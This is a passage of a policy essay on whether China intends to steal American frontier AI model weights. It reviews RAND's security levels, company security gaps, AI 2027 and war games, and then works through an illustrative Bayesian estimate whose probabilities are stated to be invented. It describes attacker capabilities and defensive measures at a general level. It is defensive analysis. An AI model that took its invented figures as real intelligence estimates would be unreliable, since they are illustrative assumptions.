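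The experts mostly agreed about levels 1 and 2 but disagreed about the higher ones. Some thought the level 3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought nothing could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of such operations they knew about had never become public. The upper levels are therefore based partly on testimony that outsiders can't check.

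### Where intention comes in

The same state can belong to both of the top two classes. RAND estimates that the leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 fourth-class operations a year, but only a handful of fifth-class ones. So whether level 4 is enough against China depends on whether China's leaders would put one company's weights among their few most important targets. RAND leaves that judgment about intention to the reader.

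Intention also affects the scores that the experts gave each method of attack, from 1 (low feasibility) to 5 (high). A score roughly estimates how likely one operation using that method is to succeed against an average technology company with level 1 security. It takes into account whether the attacker would be willing to use the method, given its cost and risk, "when necessary to steal model weights". This definition assumes that the attacker wants the weights, so intention matters only as willingness to use a particular method. A service that could storm a data centre but would never risk it might get a low score for armed break-ins.

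If a class of attacker scores 5 for bribery, an operation that tried bribery would probably get something useful from it, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone is trying. RAND also set a low bar for success, counting any step that brought the attacker closer to the weights.

The risk of theft also rises with the number of attempts. If one operation has a 20 percent chance of success, five independent attempts have a 67 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.8⁵). How often a state tries depends on how much it wants the weights, so two states with equally good hackers could pose very different risks to the same company.

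RAND's evidence about states is nearly all about the size of their cyber programs. It cites 231 offensive cyber operations by American spy agencies in 2011, a remark by the FBI's director implying that China has more than 175,000 hackers, and estimates that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million on such operations. These figures show which states could mount a serious operation, but none of them concerns AI companies.

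### Where the companies stand

According to Faisal, Reuters could not verify the Financial Times's December report that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below level 3. But Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they are "not even fully" at level 3. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts frontier companies at about the same level. In the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, a former member of Anthropic's security team called the problem solvable but unsolved.

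Anthropic's objection that RAND's assessors had not seen its internal systems is fair when applied to a fine distinction such as "just below". RAND itself warned that deciding whether a real system meets a given level is difficult and even controversial.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary of the 186-page document, explains that the company designed its current protections against criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not against the most capable state hackers or sophisticated insiders. Since RAND's third level covers insiders, Anthropic could well fall slightly short of it. The company lists ten protections, including two-person approval for access to the weights and limits on how much data can leave its network, but it redacted caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six.

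Two incidents from 2026 also show the condition of the defences, though neither involved a state. In April contractors at data-labelling firms obtained a key that let them use Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's restricted model, for about two weeks, but they did not reach the weights. In September CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, had broken into OpenAI. The second incident suggests that a small team with a good model can now do work that once took a larger team. If so, level 3 defences stop fewer attackers now than when RAND defined them.

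The companies' stated goals give little idea of when this will change. Anthropic says it is investing heavily to meet the higher standard. Anthropic (2026) describes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it promises for more capable models, as a voluntary framework, and three new versions took effect between late April and early July 2026. The revisions may not have weakened anything, but a promise the company can rewrite every few weeks is a poor guide to its defences in 2028. OpenAI told the Financial Times that it treats protecting its technology "as a matter of national importance", which does not commit it to a particular security level or date.

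Some of the companies' actions suggest that they take spies seriously. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a Financial Times report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and closed off parts of its offices, and that Anthropic has recruited from the intelligence agencies to watch its own staff. Before its stock market listing in November, Anthropic also told investors that people using false identities had applied for jobs there and that it expected more such applications.

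That disclosure is one of the few in which a developer reports attempts against itself, but it is weak evidence of intent to steal weights. North Korea's disguised IT workers, for example, mainly want the wages. Companies selling shares also list every risk they can think of, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Constantin also mentions a bug in an OpenAI meeting room, but whoever planted it wanted to hear conversations, and a microphone can't copy model weights.

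Anthropic does make one prediction about motive. According to the blogger's summary, it expects theft to become more attractive as developers check customers' identities more strictly, limit the use of their models without data retention, and make distillation harder, because these measures obstruct the lawful and semi-lawful routes to a model without safeguards. This reasoning is sound as far as it goes, and it doesn't require knowing anyone's intentions. But it only covers how theft compares with the other routes. A government that finds free Chinese models good enough has no reason to use any of them.

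### The American threat assessment

The *Annual Threat Assessment* is an unclassified summary of threats to the United States that the Office of the Director of National Intelligence sends to Congress each year. RAND cited the 2023 edition on foreign agencies' ability to disrupt American infrastructure, which is again a matter of capability. The March 2025 edition also addresses China's aims, judging that China "almost certainly" has a national strategy to displace the United States as the most influential AI power by 2030.

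"Almost certainly" means at least 95 percent on the agencies' own scale. China's published plans justify that confidence, since they state an ambition to lead the world in AI by 2030. But the judgment concerns the general wish, the first of the four steps of intention, and a state can pursue first place without theft, by spending money and training engineers. The same document accuses China of stealing hundreds of gigabytes of companies' intellectual property to get past technical obstacles. Past theft on that scale makes a collection requirement for weights more plausible but doesn't establish one, and the public text cites no order or official. Readers who combine the two passages may wrongly conclude that the agencies have said China is trying to steal weights.

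### Aschenbrenner's essay

In *Situational Awareness*, published in June 2024, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner expected AI as capable as a skilled researcher by about 2027. He argued that the leading laboratories were handing the key secrets behind it to the Chinese Communist Party "on a silver platter". For the near term he worried more about training methods than weights, because he thought the discoveries needed for such AI were already happening and could leak at any time. He thought weights would matter most later, when a stolen copy could itself do AI research.

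He offered three kinds of evidence. He described what intelligence services had done elsewhere, such as hacking phones without the owner touching anything. He argued that the laboratories' security was poor, pointing out that Google DeepMind's own safety framework put its security at the lowest level. And he cited the indictment of Linwei Ding, the Google engineer who took files out of the company by pasting them into a note-taking program and exporting them as PDFs.

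Only the last of these bears on anyone's intention to steal from an AI company, and it became weaker when the judge threw out Ding's espionage convictions. Judging by the December ratings, Aschenbrenner was largely right about security. He also made a strong argument about intention, based on motive. If a government believes that AI will decide which country is strongest, it would be strange for its spies to ignore the companies building it. But it is disputed whether China's leaders believe that, and Aschenbrenner mostly assumes they do.

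### "AI 2027"

*AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and three co-authors published in April 2025, is a forecast written as a detailed story. Its leading American developer is a fictional company called OpenBrain. By mid-2026 China's leader has become convinced that AI is decisive, and the state pulls the country's researchers together into one project. Chinese intelligence has spies inside OpenBrain, and officials debate when to use them. They expect OpenBrain to notice a theft and tighten its security, so they may get only one chance. China holds back at first, then steals the weights of OpenBrain's Agent-2 model in February 2027.

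The co-authors supported this with a separate analysis of how a theft might work, which covers capability and opportunity in detail, including file sizes, servers and insiders. They infer intention from China's position, because China is behind and short of chips, and a stolen model would close most of the gap at once.

The story puts OpenBrain at about security level 2 in late 2025 and working towards level 3, close to where the real companies reportedly are. It has been less accurate about China. In 2026, when the story had Chinese companies working under state direction, Moonshot, Alibaba, DeepSeek and others were still competing with one another, and some were giving their weights away. The forecast date of the theft has not arrived, so events so far cannot confirm or refute that part of the story.

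The debate about timing is the most useful part for an analyst. A state that expects only one chance to steal the weights might leave a badly defended company alone for years, so a lack of attempts may reflect patience rather than a lack of interest. But analysts could use this theory to explain away any quiet year, as analysts of Iraq explained away missing evidence of weapons. They can keep it testable by writing down what a patient state would do in the meantime. It would recruit people with access, keep them in place, and learn where the company stores its weights. If counter-intelligence officers look for these activities for several years and find none, analysts should become less confident in the theory.

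### War games

*AI 2027* reports that about 25 tabletop exercises informed its scenario. In such an exercise, about a dozen people play roles such as the American president, the head of an AI company or the Chinese leadership, and decide what to do as the organisers move the calendar forward. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Ross Gruetzemacher, Shahar Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions, held over four years, of another game, Intelligence Rising, in which teams also play governments and AI companies. The recurring patterns were the destabilising effect of a race, the difficulty of making agreements hold, and the importance of cybersecurity.

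A player's decision to steal in a war game is limited evidence about China, because much of it comes from the rules. The organisers decide how far behind China starts, how much a better model is worth, what a player gives up to attempt a theft and how often thefts succeed. If the game assumes that AI will become overwhelmingly powerful, any sensible player in second place will consider stealing. A real official in Beijing may not believe that premise. The player also loses nothing if the theft goes wrong, while the official has to consider his career, rivals and budget, which the game leaves out.

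The players are also mostly Americans and other Westerners, many of whom work on AI and think it extremely important. When one of them plays China's leader, the result is what a person with those beliefs would do in China's position, which is mirror-imaging. Kent saw the reverse problem in the mock Kremlin, whose members were more Marxist than the Soviet leaders they were imitating. The experiments on imagining another person's point of view suggest that trying harder wouldn't help much. Running the game 40 times instead of once makes the players' shared assumptions clearer but no more likely to be right.

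Games are better evidence about the American side, because Americans are playing themselves. The way former officials react to news that China has Agent-2 is some evidence of how Washington might react, and China's estimate of that reaction would be one factor in a decision to steal. To learn about Chinese intentions, organisers could recruit players who have worked inside Chinese ministries or companies, or run the same game with Chinese participants in China and compare how often each group steals. A large difference would be informative, although Chinese players might be reluctant to steal in front of foreigners.

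### Planning on capability

Because so little is known about intention, many security people would rather ignore it and build defences against whatever a state is able to do. Their argument rests on timing, since a leader can order a theft in an afternoon, but RAND thought some of the measures at the highest security level might take years because they involve changing how data centres are built.

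An analyst might be certain that a state has no plan to steal weights today, but put the chance that it will adopt one at 10 percent a year. If better defences take three years to build, the chance that a plan appears before they are ready is about 27 percent (1 − 0.9³). A company that waited for signs of intention would start building defences at about the time the hackers started work, and might never see the signs.

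Kent's argument against worst-case estimates is weaker here, because a company that secures its servers is not making a prediction about China that could mislead a president.

Rosen told the Financial Times that better security would mean cutting systems off from outside networks, controlling suppliers more tightly and letting fewer employees near sensitive material. Mehta (2026) notes in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* that these steps could slow the development of new models. Some of RAND's experts insisted that weights can't be safe unless at most a few dozen people have access, while others thought such a strict limit unnecessary or impractical. At security level 5, engineers could not plug an outside device into the isolated network even to fix a critical fault.

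A rough calculation with invented numbers shows why intention matters. Suppose an American developer is six months ahead of its Chinese rivals, and a set of security measures slows its research by a tenth, so that it loses about 1.2 months of progress a year. If a theft would wipe out the whole lead, the measures are worth the delay only if they cut the yearly chance of theft by at least 20 percentage points (1.2 ÷ 6). This calculation covers only the race between companies. A government worried about a foreign army using the model would accept the delay for a much smaller reduction, and so would anyone who thinks slower progress isn't bad. In each case the chance of theft still matters, and it depends on intention, so planners who say they are ignoring intention have usually assumed that rivals are likely to intend to steal the weights.

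Developers can rely less on estimates of intention if they separate security measures by how much they slow research. Many barely slow it, such as keeping track of every copy of the weights or planting decoy files that raise an alarm when opened. A developer should adopt these whatever it thinks about China's intentions. Other measures take a long time to build but don't hamper researchers until they are switched on. RAND advises companies that need to climb several security levels quickly to begin the slowest work early, alongside the easier steps. An estimate of intention matters most for measures that slow everyday research from the first day.

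Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require the companies to do more. Rosen also wants it to give them classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. A developer can study its own logs, but only an intelligence service is likely to learn that a foreign ministry has asked for weights.

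## A worked estimate of intent to take model weights

In the mid-1970s a group of CIA analysts estimated the chance of war in the Middle East with Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising probabilities as evidence arrives. According to Schweitzer's *Bayesian Analysis for Intelligence*, they agreed on four hypotheses, such as an Israeli attack within 30 days, and each analyst gave every hypothesis a starting probability. They then pooled the reports they had seen, and each analyst estimated how likely every report would be if each hypothesis were true. In one worked example, an Israeli minister's remark that the economy was one of war and scarcity raised the estimated chance of an attack from 10 to 12 percent.

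The same routine can combine the evidence on whether China intends to steal American frontier weights. The probabilities below are invented for illustration, and an analyst with access to secret reporting would replace most of them.

### Four hypotheses

The hypotheses in a Bayesian estimate must exclude one another. A state that was stealing weights might also let its companies copy American models, so each hypothesis below describes the furthest step the Chinese state has taken.

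| Hypothesis | What it means | Starting probability |
|---|---|---|
| Campaign | Officials have ordered an operation to take frontier weights, and it is under way | 20% |
| Standing requirement | An intelligence service has a written request for weights and will act if a good chance comes, but runs no dedicated operation | 35% |
| Tolerated copying | Companies copy American models and the state lets them, but gives its spies no priority on weights | 30% |
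| Self-reliance | The state wants home-grown technology and has no interest in theft | 15% |

The standing requirement has the highest starting estimate because the Soviet Union wrote thousands of such requests and a Chinese intelligence officer collected aircraft engine designs. A campaign has a lower starting estimate because it also needs someone to accept the risk. Another analyst could reasonably choose different figures.

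The list is also incomplete. Schweitzer quotes the Prussian general Moltke as saying that the enemy always has three courses open to him and usually takes the fourth. Here, a contractor might steal weights on his own initiative, or an intelligence service might want to sabotage a model instead of copying it.

### Scoring the evidence

Zlotnick, in *Bayes' Theorem for Intelligence Analysis*, writes the rule as R = P × L. P is the odds of one hypothesis against another before the new evidence, R is the odds after it, and L is the likelihood ratio, as in the Ukraine example.

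With four hypotheses, the analyst multiplies each one's starting probability by the chance of seeing the evidence if it were true, then scales the four results to add up to 100 percent. The grid used in analysis of competing hypotheses leaves out the starting probabilities.

| Evidence | Campaign | Standing requirement | Tolerated copying | Self-reliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies distil American models, probably with the government's knowledge | 90% | 90% | 95% | 50% |
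| Beijing favours domestic chips over American ones | 50% | 60% | 60% | 90% |
| Suspected Chinese hackers target technology companies, including an AI developer | 90% | 80% | 50% | 40% |
| China's spy chief describes two American models as dangerous | 50% | 50% | 40% | 40% |
| A Google engineer steals AI chip designs, with no proven link to the state | 30% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Chinese models still trail American ones by months | 80% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
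| Nobody publicly accuses a state of taking frontier weights or trying to | 70% | 90% | 98% | 98% |
| **Probability after all seven** | **18%** | **50%** | **24%** | **8%** |

The evidence raises the probability of a standing requirement from 35 to 50 percent, mostly by lowering the probability of self-reliance, and hardly changes the probability of a campaign.

The hacking row affects the estimate most and is the hardest to interpret. CrowdStrike (2026), a security company, blamed groups linked to China for more than 58 percent of state-sponsored targeted intrusions against technology firms, and said they wanted AI that China could not build fast enough. The motive is an inference. eWeek's *CrowdStrike Report Flags China-Linked Espionage Risk to AI IP* (2026) describes the activity as apparently driven by several interests, including access to the victims' customers. The 58 percent share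 also means little without knowing China's share before AI became valuable or its share in other industries. Fiegerman's *OpenAI says China-linked group tried to phish its employees* (2024) reports the clearest case of an attack on an AI developer, in which the group posed as a ChatGPT user to send OpenAI's staff malicious emails.

The two items overlap, because CrowdStrike and OpenAI may both have been watching the same sort of group. Schweitzer's analysts could rate only one of any set of overlapping items, so the table gives these two a single row. Without that row, the probability of a campaign falls to 14 percent and that of a standing requirement to 41 percent. The chance that China has gone at least as far as a requirement falls from 68 percent to 55.

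The evidence in the chip row favours self-reliance. Lawfare reports a significant delay to DeepSeek's V4 model because the company tried to train it on Huawei's processors, failed, and went back to American ones. Trying domestic chips first fits a national preference for self-reliance, but the return to American chips shows that a company will follow that preference only so far. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) describes a strategy of open release and low prices that keeps Chinese companies close to the frontier despite limited computing power. A state content with being close to the frontier has less need to steal model weights.

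The gap between the two countries' models is only weak evidence against a campaign, because a hacking unit could have kept a stolen model to itself. Just Security puts the average lag at about seven months, and DeepSeek says V4 trails the best models by three to six months. Alibaba has since published test results that place a preview of its Qwen3.8 second only to Claude Fable 5, according to SiliconANGLE (2026). Before treating that result as a sign of theft, an analyst should ask how much of it distillation and ordinary research could explain.

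The spy chief's article slightly favours the two hypotheses in which the state wants weights. Martin also mentions leaked documents that appear to describe a state-backed platform for rehearsing cyberattacks on neighbouring countries, and perhaps for training AI to help with them. These documents are better evidence than the article that the state wants AI for hacking, but they concern its own systems. The engineer's theft is equally likely under every hypothesis, so it doesn't favour any of them.

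### Why distillation settles so little

Distillation is the best-documented Chinese conduct towards American AI companies, but it barely helps an analyst choose between a standing requirement and tolerated copying. The likelihood ratio of a requirement to tolerated copying is 90 to 95, or about 0.95. If these were the only two hypotheses, the evidence of distillation would lower the chance of a requirement from 54 to 52.5 percent.

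Companies would distil whether or not their government wanted weights. Toner (2026) told the Senate Judiciary Committee that developers commonly use distillation to make training data, and that researchers largely consider it legitimate unless it is used to build a commercial competitor. The Chinese companies were building competitors and evading access restrictions, which is worse, but their motive is commercial. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek employees had written code to collect its models' outputs and had used third-party services to hide their access. A company would do this to save money. In the passage that CNAS (2026) quotes, the White House memorandum of April 2026 attributed the distillation campaigns to "foreign entities, principally based in China", not to the Chinese state.

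Repetition can make the evidence seem stronger than it is. OpenAI, Anthropic, the White House and three security agencies have all described much the same conduct. If an analyst counted the distillation evidence four times, the probability of self-reliance would fall from 8 percent to about 1 percent, even though the analyst had learned nothing new.

People who think Chinese companies act for the state disagree most strongly about this row. Mahmood treats distillation and theft as one coordinated campaign. An analyst who agreed might score the distillation row at 90, 60, 30 and 10 percent, reasoning that companies would seldom copy on this scale without direction. Those scores raise the chance of a campaign from 18 to 30 percent. To be as certain as Mahmood sounds, the analyst would also need a much higher starting probability. The argument would then be about China's record of espionage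 in general, which is more useful to argue about than distillation.

### The arithmetic of silence

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, and no one appears to have accused a state of such theft in 2026. Schweitzer's analysts scored missing evidence by adding a question to the list, which asked how likely it was under each hypothesis that only the events they had seen would occur and come to light.

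A simpler version with two hypotheses shows the calculation. Suppose the initial probability of a campaign is 50 percent, and a campaign would have had a 30 percent chance of becoming public by now. The probability of silence is then 70 percent if there is a campaign and 100 percent if there isn't.

0.5 × 0.7 ÷ (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 1) = 0.35 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 41 percent

The answer depends heavily on the 30 percent.

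| Chance that a campaign would have become public | Chance of a campaign after silence |
|---|---|
| 10% | 47% |
| 30% | 41% |
| 50% | 33% |
| 70% | 23% |
| 90% | 9% |

An analyst can get the 30 percent by multiplying two other guesses, perhaps a 60 percent chance that someone notices the campaign and perhaps a 50 percent chance that someone who knows about it makes it public. Because both figures are low, silence about weights is weaker evidence than silence about missile silos. If developers improved their monitoring or a law made them report attempted thefts, silence would be stronger evidence.

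The length of the silence also matters. A 16 percent chance of exposure each year gives about 30 percent over two years. If a campaign had been running for five years, the chance of exposure by now would have been 58 percent, and silence would lower the estimate to about 30 percent. A campaign that began last month has had almost no time to be noticed, so silence is mainly evidence against older campaigns. Analysts who update every year should count only the latest year's silence, because the starting figure already includes earlier silence.

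The table of four hypotheses puts the probability of silence at 98 percent rather than 100 where the state isn't after weights, because someone might make a false accusation. Schweitzer warned against zeros for a related reason. If an analyst treats an accusation as impossible under self-reliance, a single mistaken accusation would reduce the probability of that hypothesis to zero, and no later evidence could raise it again.

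### Checking the assumptions

Kent's analysts got Cuba wrong because they assumed Khrushchev saw the risk as Washington did. The starting estimate of 20 percent for a campaign could reflect the same mistake. Suppose the analyst chose it by imagining that Chinese leaders fear being caught as much as American leaders would. China has faced little punishment for earlier thefts, so the analyst drops that assumption and starts again with 35, 35, 20 and 10 percent for the four hypotheses. With the evidence unchanged, the chance of a campaign rises from 18 to 31 percent.

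The same analyst may also have assumed that Beijing values the most capable model as much as American companies do. Lohn thinks Beijing competes mainly for wide use. Hackers can also benefit a good deal from American models without stealing them. Martin reports that a Chinese-speaking group, including two people Anthropic identified as undergraduates, used Claude to find several previously unknown flaws in a major security product. If the analyst corrects only this assumption and begins with 10, 30, 35 and 25 percent, the estimate for a campaign ends at 10 percent.

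Correcting both errors brings the starting figure back to about 19 percent. The errors are similar in size in this example, but they may not be in a real estimate. An analyst who had found only one of them would have confidently moved the figure in the wrong direction.

One lesson of the Iraq estimate is to check whether the opposite observation would have counted the other way. The absence of an accusation passes this test, because an accusation would have raised the estimated chance of a campaign. It is less clear that the chip row passes. An analyst who takes Beijing's refusal of American chips as a sign of self-reliance should also take large purchases as a sign that it wants frontier AI, and should write that down before the next sales figures arrive.

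Zlotnick described how analysts can make the related mistake of distrusting a report because they doubt the hypothesis it supports. Analysts in 1962 doubted refugees who described missiles partly because they doubted that Moscow would send any. Someone already sure that China wants only wide use of AI could likewise distrust a security engineer's report that intruders were looking for weights. Analysts can avoid this by judging the source before considering what the report implies, which is easier if different people do the two jobs.

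Some news changes a rival's intentions instead of reflecting them. Zlotnick's example was Kennedy's public warnings about missiles in Cuba, which he meant to deter Moscow. A mechanical analyst might have counted the warnings as evidence that Moscow was sending missiles, because a president is more likely to give such warnings when missiles are coming. In a current example, mentioned by Mehta, American officials disclosed that OpenAI and Anthropic have developed software that can break certain encryption standards. The disclosure is not evidence of what Beijing had decided by November, but it gives every intelligence service a new reason to break into both companies.

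For such cases Zlotnick advised imagining that the odds were even before the evidence arrived, then directly judging what they should be now. If the answer is three to two in favour of a campaign, the likelihood ratio is 1.5, and the chance of a campaign in the coming months rises from 18 to 25 percent. That increase may be too large, since a thief might want the codebreaking method and not the weights.

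Evidence also becomes outdated. The emails to OpenAI's staff date from 2024, and policy may have changed since. Schweitzer's team handled this by dropping reports past a fixed age and recalculating from the starting figures, which they also revised from time to time.

The method is poorly suited to this question. Schweitzer thought it needed a rich flow of reports and an activity that produces early signs, and warned that with sparse information each item has a large effect on the estimate. Weight theft generates few reports and may give no early signs. His team correctly forecast that wars would not break out in the periods they studied, so the method was never tested on a case where war did break out.

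### The estimate

ODNI tells American analysts to put the main message first, explain what follows if a key assumption is wrong, and not avoid difficult judgments for fear of error. An estimate based on the example might read as follows.

In this illustrative estimate, it is likely (68 percent) that a Chinese intelligence service has at least a standing request for the weights of American frontier models, and very unlikely (18 percent) that a directed campaign to steal them is under way. Confidence in both judgments is low because they are based on China's past conduct and a few intrusions whose purpose is unknown, and no document, defector or intercepted conversation supports them. Chinese leaders probably fear punishment for theft less than American leaders do, and probably care less about owning the most capable model. The 18 percent figure is based on the assumption that these two differences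 roughly offset each other. If only the first is true, the chance of a campaign is about 31 percent, and if only the second is true, it is about 10 percent. One agency dissents and puts the chance of a campaign at 30 percent because it regards distillation by Chinese companies as state-directed. A second agency thinks ordinary industrial espionage explains the intrusions equally well under every hypothesis, and sees a roughly even chance (55 percent) that China has a request for weights or has gone further.

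Both dissents come from changing a single row of the evidence table. Schweitzer counted this as an advantage of the method, because it turns a disagreement about China into a disagreement about one item that the agencies can investigate. The percentages in brackets matter too, since 18 and 31 percent fall in different bands of ODNI's scale, and a reader who saw only "very unlikely" would not know how close the estimate was to the boundary.

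The next table scores five possible signs in advance. The starting probabilities are 18 percent for a campaign and 68 percent for a request or a campaign. The second column gives the probability of each sign under a campaign, a standing requirement, tolerated copying and self-reliance, in that order.

| What analysts might learn | Probability under each hypothesis | Campaign afterwards | Request or campaign afterwards |
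|---|---|---|---|
| Intruders at several developers ignore easier material and keep returning to the servers that hold weights | 30, 5, 1, 1% | 66% | 96% |
| A defector brings a written request for weights | 10, 10, 1, 1% | 26% | 95% |
| Developers pool two years of logs and find no such intruders | 30, 70, 95, 95% | 8% | 57% |
| Beijing punishes companies for distilling foreign models | 5, 5, 3, 20% | 16% | 60% |
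| Washington accuses another Chinese company of distillation | 90, 90, 90, 90% | 18% | 68% |

A written request would make it almost certain that China wants weights, but would leave the chance of a campaign at about one in four. The 1 percent in that row allows for a forged or planted document, and analysts who remember the Chinese official who delivered the W-88 papers might set it higher. At 5 percent, the chance of a request or a campaign would be 81 percent. The pooled logs are the only sign in the table that companies could produce by themselves. Searching them could also lower the estimate, so it is worth doing even for a developer that expects to find nothing.

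### When intention matters for a decision

Suppose a theft would cause a loss of 20 units, and a security measure that costs 1 unit would halve the chance of theft. If p is the chance of theft without the measure, the measure saves 0.5 × p × 20 = 10p units on average. It is worth its cost if 10p is more than 1, meaning p is above 10 percent.

The threshold concerns theft, so the analyst has to convert intention into a chance of theft. Suppose that chance, over the period the measure covers, is 30 percent if there is a campaign, 8 percent if a service has a standing requirement and is waiting for an opportunity, and 1 percent under the other two hypotheses. Weighting these by the estimated probability of each hypothesis gives 9.8 percent, just short of the threshold. Correcting the assumption about fear of punishment raises the figure to 13.4 percent, which makes the measure worth taking,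 while correcting the assumption about the value of the frontier instead lowers it to 7.1 percent, which does not. In this case the company's decision depends on how well analysts in Washington understand Beijing.

For many measures, the choice between these estimates doesn't affect the decision. If the cost were a tenth as large, the threshold would be 1 percent, and all three estimates would justify the measure. If the cost were 4 units, the threshold would be 40 percent, and even proof that a campaign was under way would not justify the measure, because a campaign succeeds only 30 percent of the time in this example. Better intelligence on intention is valuable only for measures whose costs fall between these extremes.

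The size of the loss depends on whether a company or a government is estimating it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that stealing weights could erase potentially years of technological advantage. That looks too high for a single model, since Chinese companies trail by months and the developer would train another. But a government also has to consider what a foreign army would do with the copy. If the government puts the loss at 100 units, its threshold is 2 percent, and it should want the measure under every estimate above, while the company, which puts the loss at 20 units, is still undecided. Lohn proposes that Congress demand assurances that developers can protect their technology before it supports them with energy, finance or relief from regulation. That would give a company a reason to act on the government's threshold as well as its own.

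The choice of security measures also depends on intent. In this estimate, a campaign has a probability of only 18 percent but accounts for more than half of the 9.8 percent chance of theft. An intelligence service waiting for an opportunity may give up when it meets stronger security, whereas a team with orders, money and time will look for another way in. A developer that protected itself only against opportunists could sharply reduce the number of attempts and still leave most of the risk in place.
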